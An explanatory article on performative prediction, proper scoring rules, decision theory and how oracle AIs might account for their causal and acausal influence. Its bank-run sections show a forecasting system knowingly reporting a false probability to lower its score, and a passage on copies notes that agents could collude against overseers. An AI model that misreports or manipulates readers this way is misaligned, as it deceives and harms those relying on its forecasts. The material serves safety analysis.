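# Causal and Acausal Influence in Prediction, and the Decision Procedures That Ignore It

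## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative prediction is a forecast that affects the outcome it is about. Forecasts of traffic, elections, prices and epidemics are often performative because people act on them, whereas weather forecasts do not affect the weather. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and traffic there grows. A forecast that makes itself wrong is self-defeating, and one that makes itself accurate is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

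Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern denied that anyone could make a correct public prediction of social events. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in the same year, replied with a theorem that if the outcome responds smoothly enough to the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after everyone has read it. Machine learning researchers took up the problem again around 2020. It also matters to a proposal in AI safety to build powerful systems that only answer questions and never act, which several sources call oracles. "Predictor" is the wider term for any system that outputs forecasts or probabilities.

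A predictor's forecast can also be correlated with things it does not cause, such as the forecast of an identical copy running elsewhere. The predictor's decision procedure is the rule it uses to select an output, including what it holds fixed while comparing options. This rule determines which causal and noncausal relations the predictor takes into account. The accuracy and safety of its forecasts depend heavily on it.

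### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. No chain of arrows may lead back to its own start. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that gives its value (or the probabilities of its values) from the variables with arrows pointing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a model of this kind predicts the effects of interventions. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines its field as the science of understanding what interventions lead to.

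To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the standard method, which is to delete every arrow that points into the variable, fix its value, and leave all the other mechanisms as they were. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after someone sets X to x, while P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y after someone merely sees that X equals x.

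A prediction market's price can be good evidence about an event without influencing it. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and they read the price as a probability. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes a case from April 2024, when an inflation figure came in higher than expected and the implied probability of a June rate cut by the US Federal Reserve fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in a day. In a causal graph, inflation has arrows to both the market price and the Fed's decision, so anyone who saw the price collapse had good reason to expect no cut. If a rich trader had instead pushed the price down on a day without news, that intervention would have provided no evidence about inflation or the Fed's decision. But if the Fed watches the market, the graph needs another arrow from price to decision, and the trader's bet could change interest rates.

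### Two kinds of influence

Causal influence is the effect an output has along a path of arrows in a causal diagram, and for a forecast that path usually runs through its readers. In an election market, for example, donors, journalists and political operatives respond to prices as well as to polls and debate performances, so a high price for a candidate can bring in money and coverage that raise the candidate's chances. A high price can also lower those chances. *Price as Focal Point* predicts self-defeating forecasts where the favourite's supporters think the race is over and stay at home, or where the trailing side mobilises in response. It predicts that self-fulfilling forecasts are more likely where no poll or expert consensus competes with the market for attention. A forecast kept in a desk drawer has no path through readers, and Zezulka and Genin use this example in *Prediction, Performativity,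 and Potential Outcomes* to illustrate a private prediction as opposed to a public one.

Acausal influence is a dependence between an output and something that the output does not cause. For example, suppose two copies of a program run on separate, unconnected computers with the same input, and each prints a probability. In the causal graph, arrows run from the program to each printout, but not between the printouts. If you see 0.3 on the first screen, you know that the second also shows 0.3, but painting a different number over the first does not change the second. So P(q | p), where p is the first number and q is the second, changes with p, while P(q | do(p)) does not. Acausal influence also arises when someone has correctly predicted the output in advance.

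People disagree about whether to call this influence. Nothing passes between the two computers, which is a reason to treat the second printout as given. But the first copy cannot print 0.3 while the second prints 0.4, so a program that compares those two numbers while holding its copy's output fixed is considering a situation that cannot occur. Causal decision theory counts only causal effects, while evidential and functional decision theory also count some acausal dependences and therefore recommend a different choice in Newcomb's problem.

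Rubi and Johannes, writing about oracles on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, apply the same distinction to predictors. In their terms, a causal oracle considers what its answer does to the world and treats its copies as fixed. An acausal oracle also considers the answers of its copies, its later instances and similar models. They describe the two channels as exhaustive, which is close to true by definition, since "acausal" covers any dependence that isn't causal. A predictor that ignores both channels is consequence-blind. Heitzig notes in a footnote on notation that an oracle can treat its own report either as an intervention, with a "do", or as evidence, which is the same choice. His construction works either way.

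### The Brier score

To train or pay a forecaster, someone has to grade the forecasts. The Brier score, from a 1950 article on verifying weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the reported probability and what happened, with 1 for the event and 0 for its absence. Lower is better. Let p be the report and f the true probability. With probability f the event happens and the forecaster loses (1 − p)². Otherwise the loss is p². The expected loss is

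L = f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p²

and multiplying out and regrouping gives

L = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

If f does not depend on p, the second term is constant, so L is smallest when the first term is zero, at p = f. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting honestly. A grading method with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

The first term is the error of the forecast. The second is the variance of the event, the part of the loss that even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, but only 0.09 for an event with a probability of 10% or 90%. The argument for honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect this second term. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and they quote John McCarthy, who stated it in 1956. If f depends on p, a forecaster can accept some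 error in exchange for an event that is easier to predict.

### A bank run with two forecasters

Suppose two copies of one system publish forecasts of a run on a bank, p from the first copy and q from the second. Half the depositors read p and the other half read q. The likelier a run looks to them, the more of them withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f = 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2q.

The figures are hypothetical, and the arithmetic on them, here and further on, comes from no published source.

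In the causal graph, the system has arrows to p and q. Each forecast affects the run through its own readers, and no arrow connects the two forecasts. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore causes the risk to rise by 20 percentage points. Because q always equals p, q rises too, which adds another 20 points that the first copy does not cause.

Write r for the report that both copies make. Then f = 0.2 + 0.4r. The report is accurate if r = 0.2 + 0.4r, which gives 0.6r = 0.2 and r = 1/3. A forecast that is accurate after publication, when people have already reacted to it, is a fixed point, and here 1/3 is the only one. To see what the score favours, put f into the formula for L. The result simplifies to

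L = 0.2 + 0.2r²

which is lowest at r = 0. At the fixed point each copy expects a loss of 0.222. If both report 0, each expects 0.200, although the true probability of a run is then 20%. The false report costs 0.040 in error. It also calms the depositors, and the variance falls from 0.222 to 0.160, which more than pays for the error.

One might not mind, since the false forecast makes the bank safer. But raise the base rate, so that

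f = 0.4 + 0.2p + 0.2q.

The fixed point is now 2/3, and the loss is 0.2 + 0.2(1 − r)², which is lowest when the report r is 1. Both copies then announce that a run is certain, which raises the risk to 80%, compared with 67% at the fixed point.

| Version | Common report | True probability of a run | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
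| Base 0.2 | 1/3 (fixed point) | 33% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Base 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| Base 0.4 | 0 | 40% | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.400 |
| Base 0.4 | 2/3 (fixed point) | 67% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Base 0.4 | 1 | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The formula doesn't include the bank's welfare. Its variance term is just as small when a run is very likely as when it is very unlikely, so the score rewards predictable results, whether good or bad.

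The same problem arises with other numbers and other scoring rules. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores better. It also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 almost never coincides with a fixed point. For two outcomes and the Brier score, the error of the best-scoring report is at most half the slope of f. The bank-run example reaches this limit, with a slope of 0.4 and an error of 20 points. In the paper's simulations of 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it produced was 0.100. These results assume a forecaster that knows exactly how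 the world responds to each report and optimises over that knowledge, and a trained system may do neither.

An accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the second version of the example, the accurate report of 2/3 leaves a 67% risk, while a false report of 0 would lower it to 40%. Zezulka and Genin describe a stylised employment office, based on a recent Austrian case, that predicts who will become long-term unemployed. If officials withhold the better training courses from people with high scores, those people do stay out of work. The prediction looks excellent, and the officials may conclude that nothing could have gone differently. Zezulka and Genin point out that we would usually like predictions of high risk to defeat themselves.

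### Several accurate forecasts, or none

On a graph of the true probability f against the report p, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal f = p. The curve cannot start below the diagonal at p = 0 or end above it at p = 1, so a curve without jumps must meet it somewhere. This is the 1954 theorem for a single event. If f always changes by less than p does, the curve meets the diagonal only once, as in the bank run above.

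When readers react more strongly to a forecast, more than one forecast can be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a bank run, where a newspaper's forecast of the risk is accurate at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable, because publishing a slightly higher number produces a risk that is higher still. The other two are stable and have the same expected Brier loss of 0.09, although a run is unlikely at 0.1 and nearly certain at 0.9. Rubi and Johannes give a simpler example from the stock market. If a highly trusted oracle predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be accurate, and nothing in the question favours one over the other. Heitzig argues that choosing among such answers is itself an act, and that a capable system could learn to pursue its own ends through whatever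 rule makes the choice.

In other cases no forecast is accurate. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half is then followed by few cases, and any other forecast by many. The sudden switch at one half rules out an accurate forecast. If the chance of distancing instead rose gradually and equalled the forecast p, the true probability of many cases would be 1 − p, and a forecast of one half would be correct.

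They also show that forecasting each policy separately avoids this problem, for example by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. The forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy, so once the policy is given, the forecast can't change that number, and both statements stay true however people respond to them. A forecaster can still have an incentive to misreport. In an example they adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a decision maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and one with 25%, and takes whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and an honest 25% for the second, the decision maker takes the second, and the expected loss drops to about 0.19. This halves the decision maker's chance of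 success, and no outcome exposes the false forecast because nobody tries the first action.

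## Newcomb's problem and agents whose choices are predicted

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice that someone else has already predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box and left it empty if she expected you to two-box. You know all of this, including that nothing you do now will change what the boxes contain.

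In the bank run, a forecast affects the event it predicts. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is made before you choose, so your choice has no effect on it. But the two nearly always match, so your choice is strong evidence about what is in the opaque box. Philosophers still disagree about whether that evidence should count when you decide. The same question arises for AI systems. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that other agents can copy or read an AI system's code and weights, whereas people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour. How trained models actually choose in such problems is a separate empirical question.

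### One box or two

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each option by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that you take that option. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works through the figures, counting each dollar as one unit of value. If you one-box, the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.

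If you two-box, you get the $1,000 for certain, but the probability of the million falls to 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, even with a much worse predictor. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, assumes 90% accuracy and gets expected values of 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. For an accuracy of a, these values are 1,000,000a and 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected value at any accuracy above 50.05%.

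Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by their effects. Let s be your probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Your choice has no effect on the contents, so the calculation uses the same s for both options. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000s. Two-boxing is worth

s × 1,001,000 + (1 − s) × 1,000 = 1,000,000s + 1,000.

Two-boxing is better by 1,000, whatever s is.

Kment sets out a related argument for two-boxing, which goes back to Nozick. If you could look into the opaque box before choosing, you would take both boxes whether you saw the million or nothing. You already know what you would do with more information, so it seems you should do the same without it.

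Evidentialists reply by asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. One-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Causalists answer that the predictor offered the one-boxers a better pair of boxes. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty has still done as well as anyone could with those two boxes.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version MacDermott and colleagues use, your opponent runs the same source code as you. You know you will both make the same choice, but you can only find out which one by deciding.

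For example, suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player $3 and mutual defection pays each $1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Let c be your probability that the copy cooperates. CDT holds c fixed, so cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c. Defecting is better by 1 + c, whatever c is. Under EDT, your choice is conclusive evidence of the copy's choice, so cooperating is worth $3 and defecting is worth $1. Two copies therefore get $1 each if they follow CDT and $3 each if they follow EDT.

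This result is not always desirable. MacDermott and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals have agents police one another, in the hope that they will expose each other rather than cooperate. Agents that cooperate with their copies could instead collude against the people overseeing them.

### The formulas

Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm is run or predicted. An agent following FDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself.

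Let D be the decision, d one of the options, O what the agent has observed, and U the utility of the outcome, meaning how much the agent values it. E[U | …] is the expected value of U given whatever follows the bar. CDT recommends the option d with the highest value of

E[U | do(D = d), O].

As before, "do" marks an intervention. EDT recommends the option with the highest value of

E[U | D = d, O].

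This formula has no "do", so the agent treats its choice as evidence. For FDT, let R be the agent's decision rule, which assigns an act to each thing it might observe. FDT recommends the rule r with the highest value of

E[U | do(R = r)].

MacDermott and colleagues propose this last definition themselves. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent selects only its algorithm's output for what it has actually observed. MacDermott and colleagues simplify this by having the agent select the whole rule.

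### Adding the decision rule to the graph

An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem needs a common cause to explain why the choice and the prediction match, such as a variable for the person's "predisposition" to take one box or two. A mechanised causal graph represents such causes more systematically by adding a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule.

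For Newcomb's problem, let P be the prediction and M the method by which the predictor arrives at it. Leaving out the mechanism behind U, which plays no part here, the graph consists of two chains from the rule to the payoff:

R → D → U

R → M → P → U

One chain of arrows runs from your rule (R) to your choice (D), and from your choice to the money. An arrow from R to the predictor's method (M) represents her knowledge of how you choose. Her method produces the prediction (P), which determines what is in the opaque box. No arrow connects D and P.

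In CDT, the intervention on D deletes the arrow from R to D. The choice then carries no information about the rule, and so none about the prediction. Every arrow in the second chain stays in place, but nothing the agent considers doing makes any difference there. Only the extra $1,000 is left to influence the decision, and the agent two-boxes. (Lonely causal decision theory, a variant of CDT, also leaves out causal effects that pass through other agents' decisions.)

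EDT deletes no arrows, so the agent treats D as evidence about R, reasoning backwards along the arrow from R to D. It then reasons forwards along the second chain, from R to M, P and finally U, and this leads it to one-box.

In FDT, the agent intervenes on R. No arrow in this graph points into R, so the intervention again deletes nothing, and its effects run forwards along both chains. A rule of one-boxing therefore produces both the choice to one-box and the favourable prediction.

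In the graph of two copies, the source code is a common cause of your rule and the copy's rule, and intervening on your rule can mean two things. You can imagine changing the compiled program on one machine, which leaves the copy's program as it was, or imagine that the code compiles differently wherever it runs, which changes both programs. MacDermott and colleagues call the first physical causation and the second logical causation. FDT uses logical causation, so its graph has an arrow from your rule to the copy's.

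Logical causation is hard to use in practice because nobody knows how to measure it. To estimate the probabilities EDT needs, one can record what similar agents choose and what they get when they face the same problem. To estimate those CDT needs, one can assign acts to such agents at random, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would show what happens when a piece of code compiles differently everywhere. They conclude that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know.

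### When both boxes are transparent

EDT and FDT agree on Newcomb's problem and on the exact copy. They disagree when the second box is also transparent. In this version, the predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects you to one-box on seeing it full. You walk in and see the million.

The graph now has an arrow from P to D, because you see the result of the prediction before you choose. EDT takes your observation as given, and once you know the million is there, your choice provides no further evidence about it. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 and taking only the second gets you $1,000,000, so EDT recommends taking both, as does CDT. But the FDT formula does not include the observation O, so an FDT agent chooses the rule that does best across everything it might have seen. A rule of taking only the second box when it is full makes it likely that the box is full, so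 the agent follows that rule and gives up the $1,000.

That can look absurd, since the agent gives up $1,000 in plain sight and gets nothing for it at that point. The case in favour is that agents with such a rule do far better on average. Someone who always two-boxes will usually find the second box empty, and expects

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Someone who one-boxes when the second box is full, and takes the $1,000 when it is empty, expects

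0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010.

Followers of CDT and EDT can do this calculation too, and they would accept a binding commitment to one-box if someone offered it before the predictor made her prediction. Without that commitment, they two-box once they see the money. An FDT agent acts as if it had made the commitment, even if no one offered it the chance.

MacDermott and colleagues call this property updatelessness, because the agent selects a rule without updating on what it sees. They show that updatelessness can be combined with other ways of calculating expected utility. The table gives their results for six theories. "Updateful FDT" uses logical causation but updates on observations, and they had not found it in earlier work.

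| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |

Updatelessness alone is enough for one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. It is not enough against the copy, because updateless CDT still treats the copy's rule as something its own rule cannot affect. Updateless EDT matches FDT in all three problems and needs no theory of logical causation, so MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute.

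Transparent boxes also share a problem with public forecasts. Suppose the predictor forecasts whether you will one-box, and your rule is to one-box only if the second box is empty. If she forecasts one-boxing, you see the million and take both boxes. If she forecasts two-boxing, you see an empty box and take only that. As in the epidemic example, no accurate forecast exists. The solution is to have her predict what you would do if you saw a full box. That depends on your rule, so showing you the result does not change it. Forecasting the number of cases separately for each policy works for much the same reason.

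### Control or evidence

Some people who would cooperate with the copy say that they control its choice, not just that its choice is correlated with theirs. Suppose you are one of the two identical forecasting programs described earlier, and you want the other screen to show 0.7. You only have to print 0.7 yourself, whether you choose the number on a whim or by very convoluted reasoning. For practical purposes, you control the other screen as much as your own.

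In a deterministic world, the past has already settled everything that you will ever cause, yet most people do not conclude that they have no control over what they eat tomorrow. One might object that you can't control what the copy does because its code had already settled it. But if people can control a future that is already settled, then being settled in advance is not enough to put the copy's output beyond their control. On this view, your choice determines which past there has been all along, without replacing one past with another.

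As with the two programs, CDT's calculation for the prisoner's dilemma includes an impossible situation. A player who is sure that the copy will defect values cooperation at $0, but no one who cooperates with an exact copy ever gets $0. The argument is weaker when the copies differ slightly or receive different inputs, because they may then choose differently, depending on how they reason.

Causal decision theorists reply that your choice is evidence about what is in the box but does not influence it. In the version of causal decision theory that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, an option's value depends on what would happen if you took it. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes would not remove it. David Lewis and James Joyce later developed versions that also cover outcomes that depend partly on chance.

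Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defends the causalist position with an example in which the options differ only as evidence. You may take the left or the right box, and both contain the same amount. If a predictor who is certain to be right expected you to go left, each box contains $100. If she expected you to go right, each contains $10. EDT recommends the left box, and an evidentialist would pay up to $90 for it. But if you watched a friend make this choice and could see inside the boxes, you would see that paying for the left box is pointless, because the right box is free and contains the same amount, whether that is $100 or $10.

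According to Gallow, people are drawn to the left box because they confuse control over what they believe with control over what is true. As you lean towards the left box, you become more confident that the boxes contain $100, but their contents stay the same. Lewis accused evidentialists of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Defenders of control reply that if the predictor is certain to be right, a friend who sees $100 in each box also knows that you will go left, so the free $100 on the right is there only if you won't take it. Causalists accept that you won't take it but insist that you could, and that if you did, you would get $100. The two sides can agree on every probability in the problem but disagree about which alternatives to compare. Defenders of control compare situations that could occur given everything the agent knows, while causalists compare situations that differ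 only in the act and its effects.

### Whether deliberation removes the evidence

A standard objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Refraining from smoking would be evidence of not having the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend it, even though it does nothing to prevent cancer. Few people feel that they control whether they have the lesion.

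Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey tried to show that EDT can avoid such conclusions. They argued that whatever makes a rational person likely to choose one way must work through that person's beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks carefully about a choice comes to know those beliefs and desires, and the choice itself then provides no further evidence. If the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke, someone who notices the desire already has the evidence of the lesion, so EDT gives them no reason to refrain. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, once you know your own state of mind, the probability of the million is the same whichever option you consider, so EDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

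Brian Skyrms found a difficulty in how such deliberation would unfold. Huttegger explains it with a model in which you gradually become more inclined towards whichever option currently has the higher expected value. While you are undecided, your choice would be strong evidence about the opaque box, so EDT favours one-boxing and you lean that way. As you become surer of what you will do, actually doing it would give you less new evidence. At some point, learning that you one-boxed would raise the probability of the million by only 0.001, which is worth exactly $1,000. The two options are then equally good, so your deliberation stops just short of certainty that you will one-box and never reaches two-boxing.

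Huttegger replaces one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds that deliberation makes EDT agree with CDT in more cases than it does in Skyrms's model. The theories still conflict if the decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

### Choosing with news from the future

The predictor in Newcomb's problem infers your choice from facts about you. Gallow asks what happens if you instead have foreknowledge, which he defines as knowledge caused by the future events themselves, for example because a time traveller brings it back. He calls its source an oracle. Gallow argues, against several philosophers, that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT.

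In one of Gallow's examples, Santa has left two presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You can put a sticker on either present, and the oracle tells you that the one with the sticker will contain the toy. Christopher Hitchcock's revision of CDT recommends putting the sticker on your own present. In standard CDT, you first take in the news and then ask what moving the sticker would change, which is nothing. In Hitchcock's version, you first suppose that the sticker is on your present and only then take in the news, which makes it certain that you have the toy. Gallow sides with standard CDT because the sticker gives you control over what to believe about the present, as the left-hand box did over what to believe about the money, but not over what Santa put inside.

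A different example leads him to refine CDT. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads. The oracle tells you that it will land tails. In some versions of CDT, the value of betting depends only on the objective chance of heads, which is still one half, so the bet is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25

and you should accept a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow's remedy is to hold fixed every fact that your choice does not affect, including how the coin actually lands. The bet is then worth −50, and CDT recommends refusing it.

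In other cases CDT's recommendation depends on what you expect yourself to do. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for you in the predicted city. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Death's prediction is certain to be right, and a is your own probability that you will go to Aleppo, then CDT values going to Damascus at a and going to Aleppo at 1 − a. The more likely you think you are to go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. Your expectation about your own choice therefore works like a self-defeating forecast with a single fixed point at one half.

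Gallow also describes the opposite case, in which a fairy godmother leaves cake in the city where she expects you to go. Expecting to visit a city now makes it look better, so either expectation can confirm itself. Foreknowledge can have the same effect. A pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. He values his life ten times as much as his savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. If b is his probability of buying the armour, then buying is worth 9 + b and not buying is worth 11 − 9b. Buying is therefore better if b is above 0.2 and worse if b is below 0.2.

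Gallow thinks the pauper would be wrong to keep his money on the grounds that he will survive anyway, because he can know that he will survive without knowing that he would survive whatever he did. If he buys the armour and survives, the armour probably saved his life, since without it he would have had a 90% chance of dying. Gallow does consider it a flaw in CDT that its recommendations shift with the agent's predictions about itself, but CDT already has this flaw in the Damascus case, where nobody has foreknowledge.

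### Bets on the past

Kment agrees with Gallow that an agent should hold fixed whatever its decision doesn't affect, but reaches a less orthodox conclusion. His argument starts from an example by Arif Ahmed in which you are certain that the world is deterministic and must either raise your arm or keep it down. Each option is a bet on whether the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you will keep your arm down.

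| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Let c be your probability that the statement is true. You cannot affect the past or the laws, so CDT uses the same c for both options. Raising your arm is then worth 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1, and keeping it down is worth c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10, so raising it is worth $9 more. But if you raise your arm, the statement must be false and you lose $1, while if you keep it down, the statement must be true and you win $1. On the usual understanding of "what would happen if", CDT therefore recommends a certain loss over a certain gain.

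Kment argues that the calculation goes wrong because it includes situations you know to be impossible, such as raising your arm after a past that rules it out. He proposes that you evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts your decision does not affect, including the past and the laws. The resulting theory is a mixture of EDT and CDT. You should follow EDT if you are certain that these facts determine what you will do, and CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average of its evidential and causal values.

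In Newcomb's problem, someone who is certain that the past has settled the choice should therefore one-box, while someone certain that it has not should two-box. The value of each option jumps when you become certain that the past settles your choice. Suppose you think the million is as likely to be there as not. If you believe that past events make one of the options 99.99% likely, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If you become certain that they settle the matter, the figures change to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities really do change that suddenly. Assuming that one-boxing is possible amounts to assuming that you will one-box, but only when you are certain that the past settles your choice.

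Joyce treats bets on the past differently. He argues that if the past settles what you do, you are not really making a choice, so you should evaluate your options as if it does not. Kment objects with another bet. Suppose you think determinism is very likely true. Betting on it wins $1 million if it is true and costs nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1 million if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning implies that you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win $1.

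Kment's theory also implies that if one of the two forecasting programs is certain that its code, its input and the laws of nature determine what it prints, it should evaluate its forecasts as EDT recommends, taking into account what each forecast implies about its copy. If the program instead believes that its output is still open, it should treat the copy's forecast as given.

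## Four ways an oracle can treat its own influence

Decision theories disagree about whether an agent should count only the effects of its choice or also what the choice is evidence of. A predictor choosing a forecast has the same options, and Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein use them to classify oracles in their January 2023 post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every relation between its forecast and the world when choosing the forecast, and consequence-aware if it takes at least one such relation into account.

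A consequence-blind oracle can know a lot about the world, including that people act on forecasts, but it doesn't use that knowledge to compare the forecasts it could make. It therefore has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Rubi and Johannes equate consequence-blindness with following lonely causal decision theory. They consider it ideal for safety, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it more likely.

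### What historical data leaves open

Developers can train an oracle on questions about the past. They ask about an event, compare the oracle's forecast with what happened, and adjust the oracle to lower its loss. No forecast can change a past event, so an honest report has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose banks in a certain condition had a 30% chance of a run. A consequence-blind oracle reports 0.3. So does an oracle that looks for ways to influence the depositors, because it finds none, and so does one that considers its copies, because their forecasts didn't reach those depositors either. All three have the same loss, so the data cannot be used to distinguish them. More questions of this kind would not help, and neither would testing on held-out questions, since those are also about the past.

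Machine learning researchers call this kind of gap underspecification. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* defines it as the gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their methods actually enforce. For example, models that do equally well on standard tests may differ in how much they rely on irrelevant information. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) adds that standard evaluations don't account for a model's inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how it extends what it has learned to new cases. For an oracle, the new cases are those where people read its forecasts and react, which may not arise until after its release.

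Rubi and Johannes describe several rules a model could learn from the same historical data. The model could forecast how the world will actually develop, or how the world would develop if the model made no forecast. It could also forecast a world in which some oracle publishes a forecast, without recognising that it is that oracle. A model can learn from old newspapers that gloomy forecasts lead to withdrawals, but not whether its own output is one of those forecasts.

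The past may not be fully independent of the model either. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post, argues that training language models to predict existing text is consequence-blind in theory, because the text existed before the model made any prediction. The argument fails once the text includes the output of AI models, and according to the post, it is unclear what a model should output when it is in effect predicting itself.

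### The bank run solved four ways

In the bank run, two copies of one system publish the forecasts p and q, and the probability of a run is

f = 0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2q.

One formula covers all four kinds of oracle. Let s be the slope the oracle takes into account, meaning how much f rises in its calculation when its own report goes from 0 to 1. The oracle's own readers and the copy's readers each contribute 0.2 to the slope, so s is 0 for an oracle that ignores both channels, 0.2 for one that counts only one, and 0.4 for one that counts both.

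Multiplying out the expected Brier loss gives

L = f − 2fp + p².

As p rises, f rises s times as fast in the oracle's calculation, so L changes at the rate

s − 2sp − 2f + 2p.

This rate is zero where the loss is lowest, which gives

p − f = s(p − ½).

The left side is the error of the report. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, derive the same condition for smooth scoring rules in general. Because both copies make the same report, the true probability is f = 0.2 + 0.4p whatever the oracle takes into account. Substituting this and solving for p gives

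p = (0.2 − 0.5s) / (0.6 − s).

The report is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 when s = 0, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 when s = 0.2, and 0 when s = 0.4.

| | Ignores acausal influence | Counts acausal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores causal influence | reports 1/3, true risk 1/3, loss 0.222 | reports 0.25, true risk 0.30, loss 0.2125 |
| Counts causal influence | reports 0.25, true risk 0.30, loss 0.2125 | reports 0, true risk 0.20, loss 0.200 |

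The more influence the oracle counts, the lower its loss and the larger the error in its report. The oracle makes this error knowingly: when it reports 0.25, it correctly believes that the risk is 0.30.

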